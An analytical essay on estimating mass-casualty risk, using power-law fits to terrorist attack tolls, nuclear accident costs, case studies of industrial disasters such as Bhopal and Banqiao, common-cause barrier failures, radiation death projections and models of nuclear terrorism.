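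The evidence for a bend is thin, however. Mohler chose the breakpoint of 80 deaths by eye, and only 43 attacks lie beyond it. The two-piece curve fits better in his test, but only at a significance level of 0.07, which misses the usual 0.05 cutoff. Reich and Porter's near-zero estimate comes from resampling 33 attacks, none with more than about 500 deaths, which is little basis for estimating the chance of attacks five times as large. In their reply, *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard argue that flexible curves can easily fit chance patterns in a small sample, and that only the power law has published explanations of how such a pattern of attacks might arise. They concede that statisticians have no settled way to compare models that use different amounts of the data.

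The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested Clauset and Woodard's method on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. The 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. In one of those two, the method tended to start the tail too low, which made the tail look heavier than it was.

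An estimate near zero is hard to accept as a forecast, because an attack of this size has happened. Even if it came from a separate process, like the tropical storms, that process has a rate. One such attack in the 58 years from 1968 to 2025 gives 1.7% a year, or 16% in a decade. This estimate is probably too high, because the threshold is set at the size of the one attack that reached it. But it is within the range of the forecasts for 400 to 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the tail.

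### Changing conditions

The method treats attacks as independent draws from a single, unchanging distribution, but the number and location of attacks change over time. Deadly attacks in the original data rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026), the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, had less than 1% of terrorism deaths in 2007 and more than half in 2025.

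White (2013) uses American presidents to illustrate the danger of forecasting from a short record. An analyst in 1864 would have predicted no assassinations because none had yet occurred. Three presidents were then killed between 1865 and 1901. An analyst in 1902 using the previous forty years would have expected about five more in the twentieth century, but only one occurred.

The yearly count of deadly attacks rose twentyfold, but the share that killed at least 10 people stayed near 8%. This is a good reason to estimate frequency and size separately and to put more effort into frequency. The steady share doesn't show that the share of far deadlier attacks is also stable, because almost all of the attacks it counts killed a few dozen people. Gill (2013) suspects that the data mix two or more eras of terrorism, and notes that they include some events that others would call war crimes. Schoenberg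 (2013) says that attacks probably come in clusters, as earthquakes do.

AI could change the number of attacks or their mix of sizes. If it doubled the number without changing the mix, the expected number of very large attacks would also double. If it lowered the density exponent from 2.4 to 2.2, the expected number of attacks as large as 11 September would roughly triple (274.9^0.2 ≈ 3.1), with no change in the number that kill at least 10 people. With about 165 tail attacks a year, as in the middle scenario, a shift of that size across the whole tail should be detectable in the data within a few years, but a change that affected only the very largest attacks would not be.

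### The cost of nuclear accidents

Accidents can have even heavier tails than attacks. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 accidents at nuclear facilities from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each, including property damage, clean-up, lost output and $6 million for every death. For accidents since 1980 that cost at least $20 million, they found an exponent of about 0.55.

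That number is not comparable with Clauset and Woodard's 2.4, because it belongs to the exceedance curve and theirs belongs to the density. In either convention a lower exponent means a heavier tail. A power law has a finite mean only if its exceedance exponent is above 1, and a finite variance only if it is above 2:

| | Density exponent | Exceedance exponent | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
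| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 2.4 | 1.4 | finite | infinite |
| Cost of nuclear accidents | 1.55 | 0.55 | infinite | infinite |

For attacks with at least 10 deaths, the mean is 10 × 1.4/0.4, or 35 deaths. Because the variance is infinite, the average of recorded attacks converges on this mean very slowly. A single attack like that of 11 September raises the average over 994 attacks by almost three deaths.

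When the mean is infinite, the average cost per accident keeps rising as the record grows longer, even though every real accident has a finite cost. This happens because sooner or later an accident costs more than most of the earlier ones combined. The 2011 Fukushima accident accounts for about 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents. To calculate an expected loss, an analyst has to assume a maximum cost per accident. Wheatley and colleagues set the maximum at Fukushima's cost and estimated a worldwide average of about $1.5 billion a year. On their curve, each tenfold increase in the maximum multiplies the average by nearly three.

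Wheatley and colleagues also found that, on a logarithmic scale of the radiation released, most accidents followed a power law but the four largest formed a cluster well beyond it. They call such outliers "dragon-kings" and suggest that, past a certain point, an accident runs out of control and becomes much worse. The cluster was statistically significant in a test on 15 accidents (p = 0.04). The evidence was weaker for costs (p around 0.1). If dragon-kings are real, a curve fitted to moderate accidents will underestimate the worst ones. Reich and Porter suspected the opposite error for attacks.

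The yearly number of nuclear accidents per reactor fell after the 1970s, and the median cost of accidents costing more than $20 million dropped from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the largest accidents became more extreme relative to the rest. Wheatley and colleagues estimate a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, though they stress that the uncertainty is tremendous.

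### Engineering models and the accident record

Nuclear engineers usually estimate risk with a probabilistic safety assessment, in which they list the faults that could start an accident, follow each one through the safety systems and combine the probabilities of failure. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* found that billion-dollar accidents happen 100 times as often as these assessments predict, and attributes the gap to the tail of the distribution. The assessments underestimate the largest accidents most, because the computed frequency falls steeply as costs rise, while the 99 recorded events follow a power law with an exceedance exponent of about 0.7.

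The comparison is rough because the computed curve dates from the 1970s and describes 100 reactors, whereas the record covers many kinds of nuclear facility. Counting reactor accidents directly avoids some of these problems. Safety assessments estimate that a reactor's core is damaged at most about once in 10,000 reactor-years, and that a large release of radiation is about a tenth as frequent. At those rates, we would expect at most about 1.5 damaged cores and 0.15 large releases over 15,000 reactor-years, the upper end of the operating experience when the paper appeared. Three accidents had damaged reactor cores, and two of them, Chernobyl and Fukushima, released large amounts of radiation.

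The models predict 1.5 accidents, and the three that occurred are unremarkable because the chance of at least that many was 19%. They predict 0.15 large releases, and the chance of at least the two that occurred was only 1%. But the estimates are for Western light-water reactors, and the Chernobyl reactor was a different design. Excluding Chernobyl leaves one large release, and the chance of at least one was 14%. The count of accidents alone therefore doesn't prove the models wrong, and the case against them depends more on the hundredfold gap in costs.

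There is good reason to expect such a gap, because the assessments usually treat each reactor alone, in otherwise normal surroundings and with a well-run staff. They therefore miss failures whose common cause reaches beyond one reactor, such as an earthquake that also cuts the roads and power lines that rescuers need. Wheatley and colleagues report that safety specialists defend the method as sound but say most assessments deliberately cover only some causes, such as faults inside the plant. If so, the mistake is to treat a partial figure as the total risk.

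A simple model of cascades shows how a heavy tail can arise from ordinary failures. Suppose each safety barrier stops half of the accidents that reach it, and each failed barrier triples the damage. A quarter of accidents then get past two barriers and do nine times the initial damage, an eighth get past three and do 27 times, and so on. The result is roughly a power law with an exceedance exponent of ln 2/ln 3, or 0.63, close to the recorded one. The numbers are invented, but the model shows that extremely destructive accidents need no special cause if damage multiplies at each step. Better prevention makes cascades start less often, but thinning the tail requires barriers that stop a larger share of accidents already under way, or that limit how much worse each failure makes them.

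### Upper limits

A power law has no maximum, but the death toll of a real event is limited at least by the number of people within reach. Mohler calculated how large the deadliest of 994 tail attacks could plausibly be. With an exponent of 2.4, there is a 5% chance that it kills more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance that it kills more than 37,000. With an exponent of 2.2, as in some of the resamples, those death tolls rise to 37,000 and 130,000. He asks whether the ordinary kinds of attack that make up most of the data could kill so many people. If they couldn't, the power law must stop holding at some smaller death toll.

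A limit on how many people an attack could kill makes little difference to the estimate for an attack the size of 11 September. If no attack could kill more than 10,000 people, the hand calculation would give 27% instead of 32%. The limit matters much more for larger attacks. Without one, the same calculation gives a 0.25% chance in forty years of an attack that kills at least 100,000 people, or 1.6% with an exponent of 2.2. With any limit below 100,000, the chance is zero. The record is not enough to determine which of these is right, so an estimate for 100,000 deaths has to start from what such an attack would require and who could carry it out.

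## Learning from industrial disasters

Industrial disasters are among the few recorded events that killed thousands of people at once. One disaster isn't enough to estimate how often they happen, but it can show why a failure that might have injured a few workers killed a large part of a neighbourhood. Analysts can compare cases by asking the same questions about each: how much dangerous material or energy was in one place, who lived near it, which barriers were missing, what warning people had, and how officials counted the dead.

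### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic methyl isocyanate gas began to escape from a storage tank at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, in central India. The factory used the chemical to make its pesticide. The factory's operator, Union Carbide India, was 50.9% owned by the American company Union Carbide.

*Health Effects of the Toxic Gas Leak*, a long-term study by Dwivedi, Prabhakar and Jain for the Indian Council of Medical Research, reports that the Bhopal tank held about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate and that all of it escaped. Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024) uses a figure of 27 tonnes from Union Carbide's investigation, so the size of the leak is uncertain by about a third. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large German and Japanese companies would not keep this chemical in large tanks.

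About 833,000 people lived in Bhopal, 521,000 of them in districts that the researchers classed as affected. Local records for 3 to 6 December show 829 deaths, 714 of them in two districts near the factory where only 4% of the city's population lived. In those two districts, 22 in every 1,000 residents died, compared with 1.3 in the moderately affected ones. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers used death rates to decide which districts were severely affected.

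Bhopal had zoned the factory's site for light industry and commerce. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005), the authorities at first approved the factory only to mix pesticides from imported ingredients. Union Carbide India later began making the ingredients there too, which was more dangerous. By 1984 demand had collapsed, the factory was running at a quarter of its capacity, and its managers had orders to close it and prepare it for sale. The company had also cut staff, training and maintenance. Three safety systems were out of use on the night of the leak, one for three weeks and another for three months. The local government knew of safety problems but feared losing a large employer.

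India's official scientific inquiry into the Bhopal gas leak examined the tank and what remained in it (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985, *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas*). A December 1985 news report, reproduced by Sikh Heritage Education (1985), quotes the inquiry's finding that "insufficient caution in design" contributed to the disaster. In 2010 an Indian court convicted Union Carbide India and seven of its staff of causing death by negligence.

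Residents had almost no warning. Nearly all were asleep indoors, and the company had given the city no information about the gas and had no emergency plan for it. When people felt their eyes and throats burn, between 60% and 82% of those in the affected areas ran outside, some into thicker gas. Dwivedi and colleagues note that people who shut their doors and windows or covered their faces with wet cloth had much milder symptoms. The company could have advised residents to do this at very little cost. The hospitals were also unprepared, because Bhopal had no system for handling mass casualties and doctors did not know which gas had poisoned their patients.

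### Counting Bhopal's dead

Published death tolls for Bhopal range from under 1,000 to about 25,000. The lowest are counts of recorded deaths, and the highest are estimates that include people who died years later.

The Indian government's count of deaths from the Bhopal disaster has grown over time. The Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023) gives the count as 2,660 in 1988, about 3,000 in the 1989 settlement with Union Carbide, 5,295 in 2010 and 5,479 in 2022. Compensation was based on these totals, so both sides had money at stake. The Diplomat's *Justice Eludes India's Bhopal Gas Tragedy Survivors* (2024) describes a survivors' exhibition showing that the government counted 5,530 women widowed by the disaster, more than its total for all the dead.

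Sarangi (2012), who works at a clinic for survivors and has campaigned on their behalf, argues for a much higher toll in *Compensation to Bhopal gas victims*. He says the medical council's study found 12,167 deaths from the disaster by 1993, and cites a state agency's finding that at least one person a day was still dying from it in 2000.

| Who counted | What the count covers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
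| Municipal and burial records | 3–6 December 1984 | 829 |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | early deaths, "conservative" estimate | 2,500 |
| Broughton | immediate deaths | 3,800 |
| Amnesty International | first three days | up to 10,000 |
| Indian government | cases accepted by 2022 | 5,479 |
| State government | claims registered by 1997 | 15,342 |
| Survivors' organizations | deaths up to 2009 | 19,417 |
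| Amnesty International | deaths up to 2024 | over 22,000 |
| Sarangi | all deaths, early and late | nearly 25,000 |

Even the death counts for the first few days differ by a factor of twelve. Overwhelmed officials could not register every body, and many families fled the city. According to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*, many more people left for good when engineers restarted the factory to use up the remaining chemical. Researchers therefore lost track of them, and no lasting programme monitored the health of everyone exposed.

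As with the cancers after Chernobyl, nobody can tell which of the later deaths the gas caused, so researchers compare death rates in exposed and unexposed districts. Between 1985 and 1993, yearly death rates for men ranged from 3.4 to 7.4 per 1,000 in the worst-hit districts and from 1.9 to 3.9 in the unexposed ones. If the gas caused one extra death a year per 1,000 people across all the affected districts, that would be about 520 deaths a year, or 4,700 over the nine years, and twice that if it caused two. A difference of one per 1,000 could easily come from something else, since the districts also differed in education and housing.

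Every estimate of the Bhopal death toll exceeds 1,000, except the partial count of 829. The disaster meets a threshold of 10,000 deaths only if the analyst includes delayed deaths or accepts the highest estimate for the first days.

### Banqiao and Shimantan, 1975

In August 1975 a typhoon brought extreme rain to Henan province in China. The Banqiao and Shimantan dams collapsed, along with sixty others. Banqiao's reservoir could hold 492 million cubic metres of water. The floods covered an area where about 10 million people lived.

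Engineers had designed the Banqiao dam to survive a flood expected once in 1,000 years, and the Shimantan dam to survive one expected once in 500 years. If floods at the two dams were independent, both dams would be overwhelmed in the same year only once in 500,000 years. But the dams were in the same region, and the same storm hit both.

Chen Xing, a hydrologist who worked on Banqiao, had recommended twelve sluice gates to release floodwater, but the authorities built five. Chen was removed from the project after he criticized the province's dam-building policy. He returned in 1961 after problems appeared, but was removed again when he kept objecting. After the disaster, Qian Zhengying, the minister responsible for dams, accepted that her ministry was to blame.

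The storm cut communications, so evacuation orders reached only some places. According to a widely repeated account, 827 of 6,000 people died in Shahedian, a community just below Banqiao that had evacuated. In the neighbouring commune of Wencheng, which had not evacuated, half of the 36,000 residents died. This suggests that a warning saved many lives, but the numbers may be unreliable, because 18,000 deaths in Wencheng would be more than two-thirds of the official toll for the whole disaster.

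That toll of 26,000 counts people who drowned. Other estimates add about 100,000 deaths from disease and famine in the following months, and the highest estimate of the total is 240,000. The Chinese government kept the disaster secret for many years, so independent researchers could not check the figures while survivors' memories were fresh.

Energy accident statistics depend heavily on which death toll is used. Hirschberg's worldwide table of severe energy accidents uses the lower figure and lists about 97,000 deaths in total. Using 240,000 for the dams would raise the total to about 311,000, with more than three-quarters of the deaths coming from this one disaster.

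The 62 dam failures in Henan should count as one event in the yearly rate of mass-casualty disasters, because a single storm caused them all. Someone estimating how often dams fail would count all 62, but should not treat them as independent evidence.

### Halifax, 1917, and Beirut, 2020

On 6 December 1917 the French ship *Mont-Blanc*, carrying high explosives for the war in Europe, collided with the Norwegian ship *Imo* in the harbour at Halifax, Canada. The *Mont-Blanc* caught fire and exploded about twenty minutes later. Before the war, harbour rules had kept such cargoes away from the inner harbour. The authorities relaxed the rules because ships waiting outside were exposed to German submarines. This reduced the risk of submarine attack but brought explosives close to thousands of homes.

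People on shore could have used the twenty minutes to get away, but few knew what the ship was carrying, and many went to their windows or down to the water to watch the fire. The crew knew and shouted warnings as they rowed for shore, but hardly anyone understood them. Vincent Coleman, a railway dispatcher who learned of the danger, stayed at his post to telegraph a warning to an incoming train and died in the explosion.

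An official inquiry in 1918 blamed the *Mont-Blanc*'s captain and pilot and the naval officer in charge of harbour traffic. Higher courts later ruled that the two ships were equally at fault. These findings mostly concern who caused the collision, but an analyst studying mass casualties needs to know more about why a ship with that cargo was passing so close to a city.

The list of confirmed dead has 1,782 names, and many accounts give a round figure of 2,000. The explosion and fires left some bodies that nobody could identify, and the wartime port was full of people from elsewhere.

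The Beirut explosion followed about six years of neglect. In 2014 Lebanese officials confiscated 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer ingredient that can explode, from a cargo ship. They left it in a port warehouse near crowded neighbourhoods without adequate safety measures. Port, customs and security officials knew it was there, and in July 2020 a security agency wrote to warn the president and the prime minister. On 4 August a fire broke out at the port, and the ammonium nitrate exploded within minutes. Nobody had told the emergency crew that went to fight the fire what was in the warehouse, and ten of them died.

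The most commonly cited death toll is 218, although some later counts are above 230, partly because injured people died long afterwards. More than 7,000 people were injured and about 300,000 lost their homes, at least temporarily. The judicial investigation met strong political resistance, and a Lebanese court removed the first judge leading it after he charged two former ministers.

The Halifax explosion released about 2.6 times as much energy as the one in Beirut, but killed about eight times as many people. Halifax had many wooden houses, and household stoves set fire to the wreckage. In Beirut, a row of massive grain silos may have shielded part of the city. An analyst therefore can't reliably estimate the death toll from the amount of explosive without also knowing what surrounded it.

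Port explosions also show why an analyst should record the source of each death toll. After an explosion at the Iranian port of Shahid Rajaee in April 2025, the judiciary counted 57 dead and an exiled opposition group claimed 250. Both figures exceed a threshold of 50 deaths, but only the opposition's exceeds a threshold of 100.

### How barriers fail together

Suppose a plant has three barriers, and each fails once in every 100 times that the plant needs it. Engineers call each of those times a demand. If the failures are independent, all three barriers fail together with probability

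0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million demands.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, such as a power cut. That cause is present in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of demands. The other failures remain independent and add 0.009³, which is less than one in a million. The total is about one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than in the first calculation.

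With *n* barriers that each fail with probability *p*, and a share β of failures from the common cause, the formula is

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term doesn't contain *n*, so adding more barriers of the same kind soon stops helping:

| Design | Chance that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three barriers, a tenth of failures shared | 1 in 1,000 |
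| The same, with a fourth barrier that has the same weakness | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three barriers, each ten times as reliable, a tenth of failures shared | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three barriers, a hundredth of failures shared | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three barriers, a tenth of failures shared, plus an independent fourth | 1 in 100,000 |

The best improvement in the table comes from a different kind of barrier. Keeping homes away from a plant is often such a barrier, because a power cut or a missed inspection does not change the distance between them.

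To get yearly rates, suppose there are 1,000 such plants and each places a demand on its barriers once every ten years. If the barriers fail once in a thousand demands, there would be a disaster somewhere about once a decade, compared with about once in 10,000 years if the barriers were fully independent. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore make a disaster that most people will live through several times look like one that almost nobody will ever see.

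A management decision can also be the shared cause that disables several barriers at once. Suppose the three barriers are independent when they work, but managers switch all of them off for the same three weeks each year to save money. About 6% of demands then meet no barrier, and the true risk is nearly 60,000 times the calculated risk. At Bhopal, several safety systems were out of use, and the factory was losing money and cutting maintenance. An analyst who looked only at drawings of the equipment would have missed this connection, so an assessment should also cover a plant's finances, staffing and repair records.

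The size of β is hard to estimate from disasters, because the barriers failed in every one on record. Many plants have had broken equipment, ignored warnings and homes nearby without a disaster. To find out how much each defect raises the risk, an analyst needs to know how common it is among plants that had no disaster. Records of near misses and inspections are more useful for this than another famous case, although companies often have reasons to keep them private.

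### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems, such as nuclear power plants, will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex: their parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators don't foresee. They are also tightly coupled: each step follows the last so quickly that nobody has time to understand a failure before it spreads. Universities are complex too, but they are loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom stops the others. Adding safety devices may not solve the problem, because each device makes the system more complex.

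The four disasters here are weak evidence for this theory. A warehouse of confiscated chemicals is not a complex system, and neither is a dam that cannot release enough water. Perrow himself later said that in a normal accident everyone tries very hard to be safe, which was clearly not the case at Bhopal or Beirut. Better management, siting or design could have prevented these disasters or made them much less deadly.

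A later accident at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, supports Perrow's argument better. The plant had much better safety equipment than the company's Bhopal plant, but in August 1985 it too leaked toxic gas. More than a hundred people needed hospital treatment, but nobody died. Perrow concluded that accidents are common but catastrophes are rare, because a catastrophe also needs an unlucky combination of circumstances, such as a dense population nearby and no warning.

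Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed with Perrow's pessimism. They studied air traffic control, naval aircraft carriers and nuclear power operations, which had few serious accidents even though they were complex and left little time to correct mistakes. The researchers called these high-reliability organizations. Staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own errors without fear of punishment. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank.

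The main weakness of this research is that the organizations were chosen for their good records, and some of them may have just been lucky. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan documented a long series of dangerous near misses in the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation.

A good safety record is stronger evidence of low risk when the organization has been at risk more often. Air traffic controllers handle millions of flights a year, so even a few years with hardly any collisions show that the risk per flight is very low. Forty years without a disaster at a single chemical plant is much weaker evidence. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with any disaster rate up to 3/40, or 7.5% a year.

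The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because a disaster can be inevitable and still be rare. A plant with a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster each year will have one if it runs for long enough, but most such plants will close first. Perrow is probably right that the rate can't be brought to zero, and the Berkeley researchers are right that organizations can lower it a great deal. Forecasts depend on the rate, so an analyst should put a badly run plant in a different reference class from a well-run one, even if both make the same product.

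### What carries over to deliberate harm

Some lessons apply to both accidents and attacks. A plant that stores smaller amounts of dangerous material can release less of it, and people who live farther away are safer. Clear warnings and prepared hospitals save lives. These reforms are attractive partly because nobody has to predict whether the next disaster will be an accident or an attack.

Accident rates cannot be used to estimate the risk of deliberate attacks. A plant's record of equipment failures contains no information about how many people want to attack it. The failure rates of its safety devices do not give an attacker's chance of success either, because attackers, unlike mechanical faults, adapt to defences.

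The tolls of industrial disasters are only a partial guide to those of deliberate attacks. Nobody chose the place, hour or weather at Bhopal, so its toll is neither typical of a deliberate release nor an upper limit for one. Bhopal also doesn't show that an attacker could cause such a release. The disaster followed years of decisions by people with full control of the site, while an attacker would have to intend to kill, act in secret and gain access to a guarded place.

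Union Carbide has long maintained that sabotage caused the leak. Amnesty International calls this claim discredited, and Broughton notes that many independent sources have disputed it. If the claim were true and employee sabotage counted as terrorism, Bhopal would be the deadliest terrorist attack on record, ahead of 11 September 2001, even with a toll of 3,800.

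## Nuclear and radioactive materials

Radiation disasters, like Bhopal, raise the problem of delayed deaths, but they differ greatly from one another. In a reactor accident, a power station releases radioactive material, sometimes over a wide area, but a power reactor can't explode like a nuclear bomb. A stray source is radioactive equipment that its owner has lost or abandoned, and it harms the people who come across it. A nuclear explosive could kill tens of thousands of people at once. No non-state group is known to have had one, so analysts have no attacks to count and use models instead.

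### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Two workers died that night, and 28 more workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within a few months. The usual figure of 31 immediate deaths includes a man who died of a heart condition.

By 2005 doctors had found nearly 7,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people who were children or teenagers at the time of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, many of whom had drunk contaminated milk. Thyroid cancer is normally rare in the young, so the increase was easy to see. It is usually curable, and 15 of these patients had died by 2005. Other cancers are too common for a small increase to show up, so deaths from them have to be projected. United Nations agencies estimated up to 4,000 deaths among about 600,000 of the most exposed people.

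At Fukushima in Japan, the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off the power that cooled the reactors, and three cores melted. The tsunami killed about 18,000 people. Nobody died of radiation sickness, although the Japanese government later accepted that one worker's fatal lung cancer was due to his exposure. Ten Hoeve and Jacobson (2012) projected about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation expects no detectable increase in cancer.

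The evacuation's death toll was far higher than that central projection. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and in the first days over 50 hospital and nursing-home patients died during the move or soon after. Fukushima prefecture attributes about 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, mostly among old people who had lost their homes and regular care. Some of those who died had fled the tsunami rather than the reactors, so the figure somewhat overstates the toll of the nuclear evacuation.

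| | Immediate deaths | Projected cancer deaths | Evacuation deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | about 30 | 4,000 (most exposed people) to 33,000 (northern hemisphere) | no reliable count |
| Fukushima | none from radiation | too few to detect, or 15 to 1,100 | about 2,300 |

Like Chernobyl, Fukushima passes a threshold of 50 deaths only if the count includes more than immediate deaths. Deaths from the evacuation show that an estimate of radiation deaths alone can miss most of the harm. They don't prove that evacuating was a mistake, since officials had to decide before they knew how much radiation would escape.

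### How low doses drive the projections

Most projections use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that each extra unit of dose adds the same risk of cancer, however small the dose. A common value is a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, the unit of dose. In 1988 the United Nations committee put the total dose from Chernobyl, added up over everyone exposed, at about 600,000 person-sieverts, which gives

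600,000 × 0.05 = 30,000 deaths

This is close to the Paul Scherrer Institute's figure of 33,000 for the northern hemisphere. Much of the total comes from tiny doses to enormous numbers of people, so the answer depends on whether those doses do any harm. An invented accident shows how much:

| People exposed | Dose each (millisieverts) | Deaths if all doses count | Deaths if only doses above 5 count | Deaths if only doses above 50 count |
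|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 million | 10 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 500 million | 0.5 | 12,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15,500 | 3,000 | 500 |

The largest group receives less radiation from the accident than most people get from natural sources in three months. About 100 million people in this group would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect another 12,500 cancer deaths.

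Studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki show a clear increase in cancer above roughly 100 millisieverts. Below that, the evidence is weaker but doesn't suggest that the risk is zero. The INWORKS study of about 310,000 nuclear workers found that cancer deaths rose with dose even among workers with low total doses. The linear model, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, is therefore a sensible basis for safety rules but a poor one for a precise death toll. The United Nations radiation committee advises against multiplying very small doses by very large populations. An analyst should report the deaths projected at higher doses separately, so that readers can see how much of the total depends on the linear assumption.

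### Goiânia, 1987

A private clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved to new premises in the mid-1980s and left a medical radiation source in the old building. The clinic did not tell the licensing authority, although its licence required it to. In September 1987 two men looking for scrap metal took the source and sold it to a junkyard. Nobody there knew what it was, and over the next two weeks it passed among relatives and neighbours. The junkyard owner's wife noticed that people around her were falling ill and took the remains to a health office, where a physicist identified the danger.

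A radiation accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987 killed four people, including a six-year-old girl. The authorities screened about 112,000 people at a stadium and found contamination on 249 of them. Thousands of uncontaminated people had rashes or vomiting that resembled radiation sickness. Protesters threw stones at the funeral of two of the victims, and buyers elsewhere in Brazil refused goods from the region.

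The Goiânia accident killed four people, far below any threshold used for mass-casualty events, but the number of frightened people would have overwhelmed most hospitals. It would qualify for the disaster database EM-DAT because it affected more than 100 people.

The failure was in record-keeping and responsibility. The authority's inspectors relied on the clinic to report changes, so when the clinic reported nothing, inspection failed too. This was a common-cause failure, like the one that disabled several barriers at Bhopal. An independently checked register would have removed the inspectors' dependence on the clinic.

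### Lost, stolen and trafficked material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material left official control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, or about 140 a year. Of these, 359 (nearly 8%) were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, 68% probably were not, and the intent was unclear in 24%. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 730 thefts and attempted thefts.

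If every unclear case were malicious, the malicious share would be about 32% instead of 8%. The IAEA (2025) listed 147 incidents for 2024, of which three were probably trafficking or malicious use and 21 were unclear. If the other classifications are right, the true number of trafficking or malicious-use incidents that year was between three and 24.

These figures count reported incidents, which rose for roughly the first fifteen years and have fluctuated since 2007, according to Physics Today. A country that installs more detectors or reports more conscientiously will add incidents to the count even if its material is becoming safer. Reporting is voluntary, and Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, suspect that governments have not reported many cases. The database also combines cases as different as contaminated scrap and nuclear material, so the total is almost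 no guide to the risk of a nuclear explosive.

Bunn and Roth (2017) report about 20 seizures of stolen weapons-usable material in 25 years. This count omits stolen material that the authorities never recovered. If they recover nine in ten stolen batches, 20 seizures imply about two batches still missing, and if they recover half, another 20 are missing. The recovery rate can't be worked out from the seizures alone. But the seizures show that such material has been stolen, so an analyst can't set the probability of theft to zero.

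### Why control of the material matters most

A nuclear explosive needs material that doesn't occur in nature in usable form, and so far only states have produced it, in large industrial plants. Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, therefore treats keeping this material out of terrorists' hands as critical. The chance that terrorists set off a nuclear explosive can't be higher than the chance that they obtain the material or a finished weapon.

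Governments can also count, guard and reduce their stocks of these materials, which they can't do with published knowledge. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council required every state to secure and account for such materials and to criminalize helping terrorists obtain them. A 2005 amendment extended an international convention on physical protection to material in domestic use, and it took effect in 2016. But the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a review that the US Congress requested, notes that Russia and the United States almost entirely stopped working together on nuclear security after 2014.

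Advice from a chatbot doesn't change who holds the material or how it is guarded, no matter how many questions the chatbot answers. Advice also doesn't replace practical experience, or remove the problem that the political scientist Jacob Shapiro calls the terrorist's dilemma. Leaders have to communicate with their people to keep a project on course, but every message or meeting gives the police another chance to discover it. The National Academies' committee points out that this problem is worst for long, complex projects, and that most groups prefer weapons they already know.

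### Two models of nuclear terrorism

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, supposes that two groups are trying to carry out a nuclear attack and that each has a 30% chance a year of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or material. Averaged over the ways of doing so, an attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding. The group then has a 40% chance of ending up with a working weapon and a 70% chance of using it. The chance that one attempt leads to an attack is

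0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

With 0.6 attempts a year, this gives 3.4% a year, and over a decade

P = 1 − (1 − 0.056)⁶ = 29%

Bunn presents these inputs as one plausible set. He knew of three to six real attempts in fifteen years, which for two groups means that each has a 10% to 20% chance of making an attempt in a given year. He used 30% to allow for attempts that nobody detected. Counting only the known attempts lowers the estimate for a decade to between 11% and 21%.

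John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, argues that nuclear weapons are out of terrorists' reach. In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), he lists twenty barriers that a group would have to pass in succession and multiplies the chances of passing each one. If the chance is one in three at each barrier, about one attempt in 3.5 billion (3²⁰) would succeed. Even if the chance is one in two, only about one attempt in a million would succeed.

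Putting Bunn's rate of six attempts per decade and his cost of $4 trillion per attack into both models makes them comparable:

| | Bunn | Mueller, one in two at each barrier | Mueller, one in three at each barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 18 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| Chance of an attack in a decade | 29% | 1 in 175,000 | 1 in 580 million |
| Expected cost per decade | $1.2 trillion | $23 million | $7,000 |

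The gap comes from a moderate disagreement about each barrier, compounded over twenty barriers. Bunn's 5.6% is equivalent to a group having an 87% chance of getting past each one. People find it hard to say whether a group's chance of getting past a particular barrier is 33% or 87%, but over twenty barriers the difference multiplies to a factor of about 200 million.

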